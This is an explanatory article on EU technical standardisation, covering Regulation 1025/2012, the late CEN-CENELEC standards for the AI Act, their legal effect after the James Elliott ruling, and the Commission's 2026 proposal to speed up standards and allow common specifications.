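# The revision of the EU Standardisation Regulation (1025/2012) and the late standards for the AI Act

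## How a technical standard gains legal effect in the EU

European Union product laws set general requirements, such as safety, and leave the technical detail to standards that private bodies write. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, depends on such standards, but they are late. Partly for that reason, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main product requirements. On 6 October 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a new regulation on how Europe makes such standards. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text, so *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) still applies.

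The division of labour between law and technical standards began in 1985 with what became known as the New Approach. Lawmakers set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, according to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The EU AI Act places its main product requirements on high-risk AI systems, which Annex III lists as including systems that analyse and filter job applications. From 2 December 2027, a company that sells such software, which the Act calls the provider, will have to meet requirements on data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and several other matters. These requirements are broad. For instance, training data must be sufficiently representative, but the Act gives no test an engineer could use to tell whether old CVs from three employers are representative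 enough. A standard on data quality is supposed to supply that test.

### From request to citation

Such a standard begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission formally asks for standards to be written in support of EU law. Under Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission may send a request to one or more of the three European standardisation organisations: CEN (most fields), CENELEC (electrical engineering) and ETSI (telecommunications). The request sets a deadline and the requirements that the content must meet. The Commission normally announces its plans in an annual work programme, but it may skip this in urgent cases. It must consult the organisations and the EU-funded associations that represent small firms, consumers and other interests. A committee of member state representatives then votes on the draft request, and a qualified majority against it blocks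 the Commission, subject to appeal.

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards for the AI Act in 2023, before the Act had passed. In 2025 it replaced that request with one on the requirements for high-risk systems, which covers ten areas, including data quality.

The organisation has one month to reply, and it may refuse. Since an amendment of December 2022, only representatives of the national standardisation bodies (DIN in Germany, for example) may decide within each organisation whether to accept a request, whether to open the work items needed to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. Others may still advise. The amendment changed less at CEN and CENELEC than at ETSI because, according to the regulation's recitals, the first two work through national representation and ETSI works through direct participation. The Commission may send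 a request only to an organisation that complies with the amendment.

A technical committee drafts the standard. For AI, this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. The law requires consensus but does not define it. In standards work, consensus usually means that nobody sustains an objection on an important point. This does not require unanimity, but a determined minority can still delay a draft for a long time. During drafting, the national bodies may not publish their own standards that would prejudice the European one.

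Commission officials attend the drafting work but do not write the standards. When the European Commission answered the Ombudsman, seven of them were observers and counsellors in JTC 21. They explain the Act to the experts and point out early where a draft departs from it. CEN and CENELEC must also report on progress every six months. The Commission considers that it has no power to interfere with the technical content, provided that the procedure is lawful and the text meets the legal requirements.

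Once the committee has a stable draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. The national bodies circulate the draft in their countries, collect comments and pass them to the committee, which reviews them before the national bodies vote. Regulation 1025/2012 leaves most of this procedure to the organisations' own rules, but requires them to take account of comments from one another and from the Commission, and to reply within three months. Consumer groups, trade unions and small-business associations can take part in the discussion, but they have no vote unless the organisations' rules give them one. If the vote fails, the draft goes back to the committee or the project ends. If it succeeds, the draft becomes a European standard, and the national bodies must eventually withdraw any conflicting national standards.

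At this point the standard exists but has no legal effect in EU product law. Article 10(5) requires the Commission, together with the organisations, to assess whether the text complies with the request. For years the Commission relied on outside consultants for this, known as HAS consultants (from "harmonised standards"). Their check before citation is called the HAS assessment. According to the Commission, drafts in those years often reached the end of the process with defects that led to rejection or another round of revision. For the AI Act, the Commission has decided to use its own staff from its AI Office and its science service, the Joint Research Centre. About a dozen officials tried this out in February 2025 by reviewing all the drafts that then existed.

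If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must cite it, which means publishing its reference "without delay" in the Official Journal of the EU, where EU laws appear. The Official Journal prints the standard's number and title but not its text. If the Commission finds part of the standard inadequate, it may cite the standard with a restriction that withholds legal effect from that part. If the standard fails the assessment, the Commission does not cite it. Anyone may still follow it, but without legal benefit.

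Under Article 11, a member state or the European Parliament may lodge a formal objection, with a detailed explanation, that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults experts and decides whether to publish, restrict or refuse the standard's citation. If the standard has already been cited, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The committee of member states only advises on new citations, but its vote can block a decision about an existing one.

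### What makes a standard harmonised

Under Regulation 1025/2012, a harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three European standardisation organisations has adopted at the Commission's request, for use in applying EU harmonisation legislation. This legislation sets common rules for products across the single market. The definition does not require the Commission to have cited the standard in the Official Journal. A standard can therefore be harmonised but give a company no legal benefit, because the Commission has not yet cited it or has declined to.

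Without a request from the Commission, a standard is an ordinary European standard. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can adopt these on their own initiative, through much the same drafting and voting.

International standards come from three bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one, and they prefer to do so where it fits the law. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation, does not fit the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard. The job-screening company may find ISO/IEC 42001 useful for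 organising how it manages AI, but a certificate under it does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

The legal requirements are in the AI Act itself and bind every provider, whether or not a standard exists. An authority can penalise a provider for breaching the Act, but not for ignoring a standard.

### The job-screening company with and without a standard

If the Commission has cited the standard on data quality and the company follows it, authorities must presume under Article 40 of the EU AI Act that the system meets the data requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity is valuable in practice because, according to the Commission, it shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, so an authority that doubts the system has to show what is wrong with it.

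Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", so a company that follows a standard on data quality gets no presumption that it meets the Act's requirements on human oversight. Each cited standard will include an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, which should make it easier to see which requirements the standard covers.

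From the wording of Article 40 of the AI Act alone, it is hard to be sure what presumption of conformity the company would gain from the quality management standard that the Commission has requested. For high-risk systems, the article's first paragraph ties the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, but the duty to run a quality management system is in Section 3. The Digital Omnibus added a passage to Article 40 that does mention a presumption for Section 3, but that passage concerns standards for complying jointly with the AI Act and other product laws.

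If no cited standard exists, or the company prefers its own methods, it may still sell the system, because Recital 121 of the EU AI Act treats harmonised standards as a means of showing conformity and leaves room for others. Every provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation, and under point 7 of Annex IV, a company that has applied cited standards lists them there. A company that has applied none must describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements, and list any other standards and specifications it used. For its training data, the job-screening company would have to explain what it measured, which thresholds it chose and why it thinks its CVs represent the people who will apply, without knowing whether an authority will agree. Smaller companies may use a simplified form but must meet the same requirements.

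The assessment procedure is the same in both cases. Under Article 43, providers of job-screening systems assess their own conformity, with no outside certifier. Under Annex VI, they verify that their quality management system complies with the Act and examine their technical documentation against its requirements.

Missing standards mean more paperwork and less certainty for the recruitment company, but providers of biometric systems are worse off. They may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself under Article 41. Otherwise they must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a public authority has designated to carry out assessments.

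### Voluntary, yet part of EU law

Under Regulation 1025/2012, compliance with a standard is by definition "not compulsory", but following a cited standard still changes a company's legal position. The question of how both can be true reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a dispute about a cracked building.

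James Elliott, a construction firm, built a youth centre at Ballymun in Dublin, using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under the floors. The floors and ceilings cracked, making the building unusable. The repairs cost James Elliott €1.5 million, and it sued Irish Asphalt. The Irish High Court traced the damage to pyrite, a mineral containing sulphur, and found that the rock did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard for aggregates. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether that court had jurisdiction to interpret such a standard. National courts can refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice, but CEN, which wrote the standard, is a private body.

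The Court held that it did. It reasoned that a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published "forms part of EU law", because one has to consult the standard to know whether a product enjoys the presumption. The Court also pointed to the Commission's control over the process. A private organisation develops the text, but the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and the standard has no legal effects until the Commission publishes the reference. The Court accepted that manufacturers may prove compliance by other means, but found that this did not change the effects a standard has when a manufacturer does use it. One of those effects is that governments may not impose additional requirements on the products concerned.

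The standard does not bind the company, which can take another route. But if the company follows the standard, authorities must give that choice its legal consequences. The judgment does not settle how free the company really is when the other route brings more documentation and more uncertainty.

The presumption does not settle every lawsuit either. EN 13242 prescribed a particular test for sulphur, set out in another standard that CEN had adopted without a request from the Commission, and the Irish court asked whether only that test could prove a breach. The Court of Justice replied that, in a contract dispute, the harmonised standard did not bind the national court on how to establish conformity or the date at which to assess it. The EU law behind the standard governed market access and left proof between buyer and seller to national rules. By the same logic, Article 40 would probably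 not be enough to defeat a claim by an employer who bought screening software that did not do what the contract promised.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the phrase "part of EU law". The *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* confines it to the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, sees the judgment as preparing the way for judges to become more deeply involved in technical standardisation. The narrow reading has some support, since the Irish court had asked about jurisdiction. But the Court based its answer on the legal effects of citation, which exist whether or not a national court refers a question.

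The Commission changed its practice after the James Elliott judgment. It revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for officials on when a standard qualifies for citation, and moved citations from the Official Journal's series for notices to its series for legislation. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission also accepted responsibility for "detailed monitoring" of the drafting and said that it keeps looking for ways to improve its assessments to avoid legal challenges. In 2024 the Court built on James Elliott in a ruling on free access to standards.

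## Why standards for the AI Act are late

The job-screening company still has no cited standard for its training data. By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act, on quality management, and JTC 21 was still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated that month).

CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines that the Commission gave them for the standards, the second of which was 31 August 2025. There was also no cited standard on 2 August 2026, when the high-risk requirements were originally due to apply. The 2026 date mattered more to companies, which would have had to comply without a cited standard.

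The AI standards look less slow when compared with the usual pace of European standards. The average quoted in the debate on revising Regulation 1025/2012 is six years per standard. That figure means little without knowing whether it runs from the request or the first draft, and whether it ends at publication or citation. But the first AI standard took three years and five months from request to citation, the longest of these spans, so it was faster than the average however the average is measured. The other AI standards would reach six years only if they slipped to May 2029.

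### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, but the AI Act did not appear in the Official Journal until 12 July 2024. For almost fourteen months, JTC 21 drafted standards for a bill that Parliament and the Council could still change. It then had about nine months left before the deadline.

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the 2023 request. It kept the same scope but aligned the requirements with the final Act, and it called for progress reports every three months instead of six. It also set a new deadline for the standards of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work programme, so the Commission could have received it about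 a week before the finished standards were due.

It is hard to see how anyone could have expected to meet the new deadline, which the decision sets in 2025. JTC 21's secretariat gave it as August 2026 when it briefed national officials in September 2025, in slides circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

The request lists ten subjects:

- risk management
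- the governance and quality of datasets
- logging
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It relies instead on a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

The requested content is unusual for product standards. The European Commission wants the standards to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and to include, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The standard in the James Elliott case could prescribe a laboratory test for sulphur in crushed rock. A standard for job-screening software needs a comparable way to check for unfair treatment of applicants, but engineers have much less settled practice to draw on in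 this area.

JTC 21 could borrow from international standards only where they fitted the Act, and in 2024 it declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The decision gave it more control over the text but also more to write.

### The emergency measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, stopped registering new AI projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The freeze lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the working groups have dealt with the comments.

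Two weeks later the boards asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry, without the usual formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

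Both measures save time but weaken consensus. A small group can settle wording that a full working group might argue over for months, but the other experts then have less influence on the text. If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. Companies could therefore receive a standard with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

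The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that several members of the committee had warned that the measures could undermine consensus. In *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025), the news service MLex also noted opposition from several key people. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The chair of JTC 21 then drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

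The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to go to enquiry under the new rules. The working group unanimously agreed the text on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry opened on 30 October, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* ("pr" marks a draft). The enquiry closed in January, and the draft failed. It fell short on both the number of national members in favour and the vote weighted by population, and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

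So a text that every expert present had accepted did not satisfy the experts' own national bodies. The shortcut may have made this worse by giving national bodies that wanted changes a reason to vote no, since they knew that a positive result could postpone their comments to the next version. Nothing on record shows that any of them reasoned this way.

Because the enquiry had failed, the draft needed a formal vote after all. The project editor prepared responses to the comments, and the experts scheduled five days in London in early March for the points still in dispute. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality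 management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

### Where the other standards stand

Three more CEN-CENELEC drafts went out to enquiry in May 2026: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging. The remaining main drafts were "under development" in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

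| Subject | Standard | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
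| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

Accuracy and robustness are missing from the table because JTC 21 has reorganised that part of its programme more than once. In early 2025 it had a single "trustworthiness framework". By autumn the framework had two parts, the second on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 the framework's number covered three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Luxembourg sheet's list of major projects then included no general standard on accuracy and robustness.

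The one cited standard concerns how a provider runs its organisation. None of the requirements for the AI system itself, such as those on data, logging and human oversight, had a cited standard by October 2026. The standards on datasets and bias matter most for the job-screening company and are among the furthest behind. JTC 21 planned to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before any enquiry.

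Most of the standards will probably miss the target of late 2026. The catalogue gives forecast publication dates of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, before the logging standard is due, unless the Commission extends or replaces it.

### How the delay changed the law

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for a Digital Omnibus on AI would have tied the start date of the high-risk requirements to the availability of standards. The requirements would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would have applied on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

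Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept the two final dates. High-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as job-screening software, must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Parliament approved the text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems.

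A fixed date is easier to plan for. Under the Commission's draft, a company would not have known its deadline until the Commission announced that support was ready, and might then have had only six months. The Commission could also have influenced the start date by how quickly it assessed and cited standards. But the fixed dates will apply even if the standards are not ready, and another postponement would need another law.

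The recitals of the European Union's omnibus justify waiting on the grounds that, without standards or other guidance, companies would have faced much higher costs and the requirements might not have worked in practice. Many member states had also not yet set up the authorities and conformity assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. This delay would have affected providers of biometric systems most, because without standards they would have had to go to notified bodies, and the arrangements for designating those bodies were late too.

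Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the delay only gave Brussels more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she is largely right about the omnibus, which eased some rules for smaller firms and for machinery but kept the main requirements. Waiting sixteen months does not help if the requirements themselves are excessive, but it gives companies the time they needed if the problem was missing standards, provided that the standards arrive before the delay ends.

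EN 18286 gives a rough idea of whether they will. It took just under a year from the opening of its enquiry to citation, including the failed vote. At that pace, the drafts that went out in May 2026 would be cited in April or May 2027, leaving companies about seven months to apply them. If the datasets standard reached the Commission in June 2026 as planned and waited five months for its enquiry, the same pace would put its citation at the end of October 2027. The job-screening company would then have about a month to check its CVs against the standard. A successful enquiry could bring citation forward, while another failed one could leave the company no time at all.

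The delay also leaves the people whom the requirements protect worse off. Under the omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the requirements apply can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A job-screening product launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk requirements. Postponing the start date gave providers sixteen more months to launch such products.

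Parliament and the Council want the Commission to request standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law. Those standards are supposed to build on the cited AI Act standards, most of which do not exist yet.

### Who causes the delay

In September 2025, JTC 21's secretariat told national officials that the standards were late because they are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The workload was heavy enough for the committee to have a health and safety paper on managing stress, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The history of EN 18286 supports the point about consensus. Repairing its failed enquiry took from late January to June, even though the subject was one of the more familiar on the list because international work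 on AI management systems already existed.

Another explanation is that the Commission requested the standards too early, and the dates give this considerable support. EN 18286 took about 41 months from the first request to citation, and nearly fourteen of these passed before the final Act existed. During that time the committee could work on matters that the negotiations were unlikely to change, but it could not settle how each clause of a standard matched an article of the Act. The Commission had a reason to start early, since waiting for the final text would have left even less time before August 2026. The underlying mistake was probably the Act's timetable, which allowed about two years from the law's publication to complete the standards, very little time if standards normally take anywhere near six years.

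Industry groups such as DIGITALEUROPE, which represents digital companies, complain that the Commission's part in the process is slow, both in HAS assessments and in citation. CEN and CENELEC and German industry make the same complaint. The AI standards offer little support for the complaint about citation, since the Commission cited EN 18286 eleven weeks after CEN and CENELEC announced its publication. The Commission's own staff also assess the AI standards, so delays by HAS consultants cannot explain why these are late.

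The Commission's influence is easier to see before the enquiry, when JTC 21 now sends it the drafts. The risk management draft was ready in December 2025 and went to enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft had reached the Commission by November 2025 and also went to enquiry in May. EN 18286, by contrast, went to enquiry only two weeks after the working group agreed on it. The Commission was probably not responsible for all of the longer gaps, which may include time for revision, translation and, for risk management, approval of a new scope. Still, a check that takes several months for each draft is a significant delay. The argument for it is that problems are easier to fix before the enquiry than after the vote, when the national bodies may have to start again.

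On this evidence, the new subject matter and the early request explain more of the AI delay than the Commission's assessments do. This may not hold in other sectors. A committee updating a standard for an established product can draw on decades of practice and works under a law already in force, so slow assessment or citation might well be the main cause of its delays.

For the same reason, AI is only part of the case for revising Regulation 1025/2012, which governs standards for many kinds of products. The Commission published its evaluation of the regulation in July 2025, three months before the emergency measures and a year before the omnibus became law. The revision was therefore under way before the AI delay had its most serious consequences. The delay added political urgency, since Parliament and the Council had to postpone major parts of the AI Act partly because its standards were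 not ready.

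## What the Commission proposes when a standard is late

The Commission announced the revision of Regulation 1025/2012 in January 2025, in its Competitiveness Compass, a strategy for the EU economy. From 24 September to 17 December it held a public consultation on making standard-setting faster, more responsive to policy and more open to small firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on upcoming revision of European Standardisation Regulation*. Responses came from industry, including BusinessEurope's *Proposal for a revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025), and from the internet standards community, including the Internet Architecture Board, whose comments were published on the closing day (IAB, 2025). The proposal was due in the third quarter of 2026, according to EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary of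 a March hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee. The Commission completed its impact assessment at the end of May and presented the proposal on 6 October. Parliament and the Council are now considering it, and both can amend it. Interest groups are still publishing their positions, including SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which three small-business organisations issued on 3 December.

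According to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, the Commission had intended to present the proposal as part of a "European Product Act". (KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work.) The package was also to revise the New Legislative Framework, the common rules behind EU product laws, and the market surveillance regulation, which governs how authorities check products. CEN-CENELEC's *European Product Act* supported this plan because it would keep the three laws aligned. However, the Commission's October announcement presented the standardisation regulation as a separate proposal and did not mention the Product Act. If the three laws now move at different speeds, Parliament and the Council could settle the rules on standards before they know what the product rules will be.

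### Ways to save time

The proposal would introduce clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Requests already contain deadlines, and CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines for the AI standards and kept drafting. Clearer deadlines would mainly help by settling when the Commission may stop waiting and try something else, since they will not make a difficult text easier to agree on.

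The Commission would also let "interim deliverables" support conformity, so that new products can reach the market while a committee finishes the full standard. For the job-screening company, this might be a document on how to record where its CVs came from and whom they leave out, published while the experts still argue about how representative the data must be. The company would have guidance sooner, but it might have to redo its work if the final standard differed. The document's usefulness also depends a lot on whether "support" means a full presumption of conformity or only that the document counts as good evidence.

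Small firms seem to hope for the presumption of conformity. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release from the same three small-business organisations, SMEunited president Davide Galli welcomed the idea of citing technical specifications because small companies could then benefit from the presumption sooner. In standards work, a technical specification is a document that a committee can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs, which makes it quicker to produce but more likely to change.

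The proposal would allow greater use of specifications developed outside the European system, under defined conditions and safeguards. Regulation 1025/2012 already lets the Commission identify such specifications for information technology, mainly so that public buyers can refer to them in tenders. Wider use would save the most time in fields with mature specifications, such as internet protocols. It would have helped less with AI, where ISO/IEC 42001 was available but did not fit the Act.

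The proposal might also change who writes the standards. The Commission could send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, according to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article by a Greek open-technology organisation. The small-business groups call these other bodies Designated Standards Development Organisations. The Commission's announcement describes a smaller role, in which other organisations could "contribute to technical work" where needs are urgent or highly specialised. An organisation that contributes to a CEN draft still works within CEN's procedure, which includes a public enquiry and national votes, but one that receives its own request might not.

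ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ supports this change and considers it perhaps the most important in the proposal. It argues that many of the standards that matter most in information technology come from organisations without formal EU recognition, and that using them would relieve the three recognised bodies and involve the right people from the start. The small-business groups see a risk of fragmentation unless the Commission uses designated organisations only as a strict last resort, because a small firm that can barely afford to send someone to one committee would have more committees to follow. Both could be right, since an organisation that already has the experts can work faster, but each added organisation makes the system harder to keep track of.

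### Six years, four years and the AI standards

The Commission estimates that the average standard would take four years instead of six if all its measures took effect. The Spanish version of its announcement, *La Comisión adopta una propuesta para acelerar el desarrollo de normas* (2026), also gives only this combined saving. It therefore does not show how much of the saving would remain if, for instance, Parliament and the Council removed designated organisations from the text. Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, also reports savings of 300 million euros a year. That figure presumably depends at least partly on the time saved, so it would be lower if the measures saved less time.

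The Commission first requested the AI standards in May 2023. If they took six years, they would arrive in May 2029, about seventeen months after job-screening systems have to comply on 2 December 2027. If they took four, companies would have them in May 2027, with about seven months to apply them before that deadline.

The reform matters less for AI than this comparison suggests. Under the existing rules, EN 18286, the quality management standard, took less than three and a half years, and the logging standard is due almost exactly four years after the first request. JTC 21 is already working at roughly the pace the Commission hopes to make normal, though with emergency measures and a lot of strain.

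An average is also a poor guide for a company that needs several standards at once. If each of the ten subjects in the AI request had an independent 50% chance of being ready within four years, the chance that all ten would be ready is one in 1,024. The real odds are better, because one committee handles the whole programme and whatever speeds up one draft probably helps the rest. But the slowest standard will take longer than the average, and until it is ready the company cannot claim the presumption of conformity for its whole system.

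### When the Commission may write the rules itself

If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications. It already has this power for AI, under Article 41 of the AI Act, but only after a request has failed. The Commission must have asked for a standard, and one of these things must have happened:

- no European standardisation organisation accepted the request
- the organisations missed the deadline
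- the standards do not comply with the request
- the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights

Even then, the Commission may act only if it has not cited a standard that covers the requirements and does not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period". It must tell the committee of member states that it considers these conditions met, and it must consult the AI Act's advisory forum of outside interests while drafting. A committee of member states then votes on the text.

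For the job-screening company's training data, the missed deadline is enough to show that the request failed. It is less clear whether a citation in late 2027 would come within a "reasonable period", a term the Act does not define. The company could argue that a standard arriving a month before the requirements apply is no use to it, but the Commission could answer that its own text might not be ready any sooner.

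Article 41 covers the requirements for the high-risk system itself, so the Commission could not have used it to replace the standard on quality management. It also covers general-purpose models, but the Commission has not requested standards for those, so no request can have failed.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. A provider may still choose another method, but must justify its solution as at least equivalent, which makes a common specification harder to ignore than a standard. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the common specification or the overlapping part.

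In May 2025 the Commission proposed looser conditions for other products in its Omnibus IV package. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), or COM(2025) 504, would amend seven regulations, including those on machinery and batteries. A sister proposal covers thirteen directives. According to *Is standardization too important to be left to standardizers?*, by the consultancy Kreab, the package addresses cases where harmonised standards do not exist, are unavailable or are insufficient, or where there is an urgent need. The Commission could then act because a matter was urgent, whereas under Article 41 of the AI Act it must wait for a request to fail.

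Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 9 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*, Parliament approved the regulation on 24 November by 622 votes to 2, with 38 abstentions, and it will apply 30 months after it enters into force. The earliest it could apply is therefore mid-2029.

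| | AI Act, Article 41 | Omnibus IV, as proposed in May 2025 | The 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | High-risk AI systems and general-purpose models | Products under other EU laws, such as machinery and batteries | European standardisation in general |
| Main ground | A request has failed and no citation is expected within a reasonable period | Standards are missing, unavailable or insufficient | A "targeted fallback" where harmonised standards are missing |
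| Urgency | Not a ground in itself | A ground in itself | A reason to involve other standards organisations |
| Status | In force | Approved by Parliament on 24 November 2026, with formal adoption by the Council to follow | Before Parliament and the Council |

ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ says the procedure in the 2026 proposal differs from the one in Omnibus IV, and it wants the Commission to settle on a single approach. The Commission published the two proposals less than seventeen months apart, and Parliament approved Omnibus IV seven weeks after the 2026 proposal came out. A manufacturer whose product falls under several laws could face several sets of conditions for the same instrument.

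Omnibus IV does not change Article 41, since the AI Act is not among the laws it amends. The October announcement does not mention a change to Article 41 either. Unless the new regulation expressly amends Article 41, the article's conditions would probably still apply to AI, because a specific rule normally takes precedence over a general one. The new regulation could still affect Article 41 indirectly. The article refers to requests and deadlines under Regulation 1025/2012, so once that regulation is repealed, the new rules on deadlines would help determine when an AI standard counts as late.

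### The dispute over common specifications

The argument for common specifications is that companies need a recognised way to show that they comply before the requirements apply, and the standards organisations do not always provide one in time. On this argument, the Commission should produce a text itself if it can write an adequate one sooner without damaging the system that normally produces standards.

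The AI Act is evidence for the first half of this argument. Kreab objects that the system "most often delivers". That may well be true, but a fallback is meant for the times when it does not. Most of the dispute is about whether the Commission could do better, and what would happen to the standards organisations if it tried.

The Commission might not do better than JTC 21 on AI. Its officials would face the same lack of settled practice that has slowed JTC 21, and they would have fewer people. As Kreab points out, market players supply most of the time, money and know-how in European standardisation. The Commission has some expertise in the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre. It also plans a Centre of Excellence for European standardisation, though ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ thinks the centre's appointments and working arrangements need more thought. For now, the Commission looks better equipped to check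 a technical text than to write one from scratch.

The Commission could save time by starting from what the committees have already written, but copyright is an obstacle. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes the problem for specifications that build on ISO and IEC texts. If the Commission leaves those texts out, European rules diverge from international ones, and exporters might have to test the same product twice. If it reproduces them without paying, it risks legal disputes and strains cooperation with the organisations that wrote them. The objection about divergence applies somewhat less to the AI standards, because JTC 21 has already departed from international standards where they did not fit the Act.

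Common specifications also need less agreement than standards. Article 41 requires consultation but not a public enquiry like the one that sent EN 18286 back for revision, so more mistakes could remain in the final text. The lighter process is easier to defend when the disputed point is political. A committee of governments has a better claim than a private body to decide, for example, how much unequal treatment of job applicants the law should tolerate. The process is harder to defend for test methods, where it helps to have many engineers look for errors.

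The critics' broader worry is that common specifications will become an alternative to working through the standards organisations. A company that dislikes where a draft is heading might stop compromising if it expects a better result from the Commission. But the threat of a common specification could also push a divided committee to agree before it loses control of the subject. Nobody has much evidence on which effect is stronger. The repeal rule in Article 41 prevents two texts from permanently covering the same requirements, but after the repeal, a company that had built its checks around the common specification would have to compare them with the new standard and perhaps change them.

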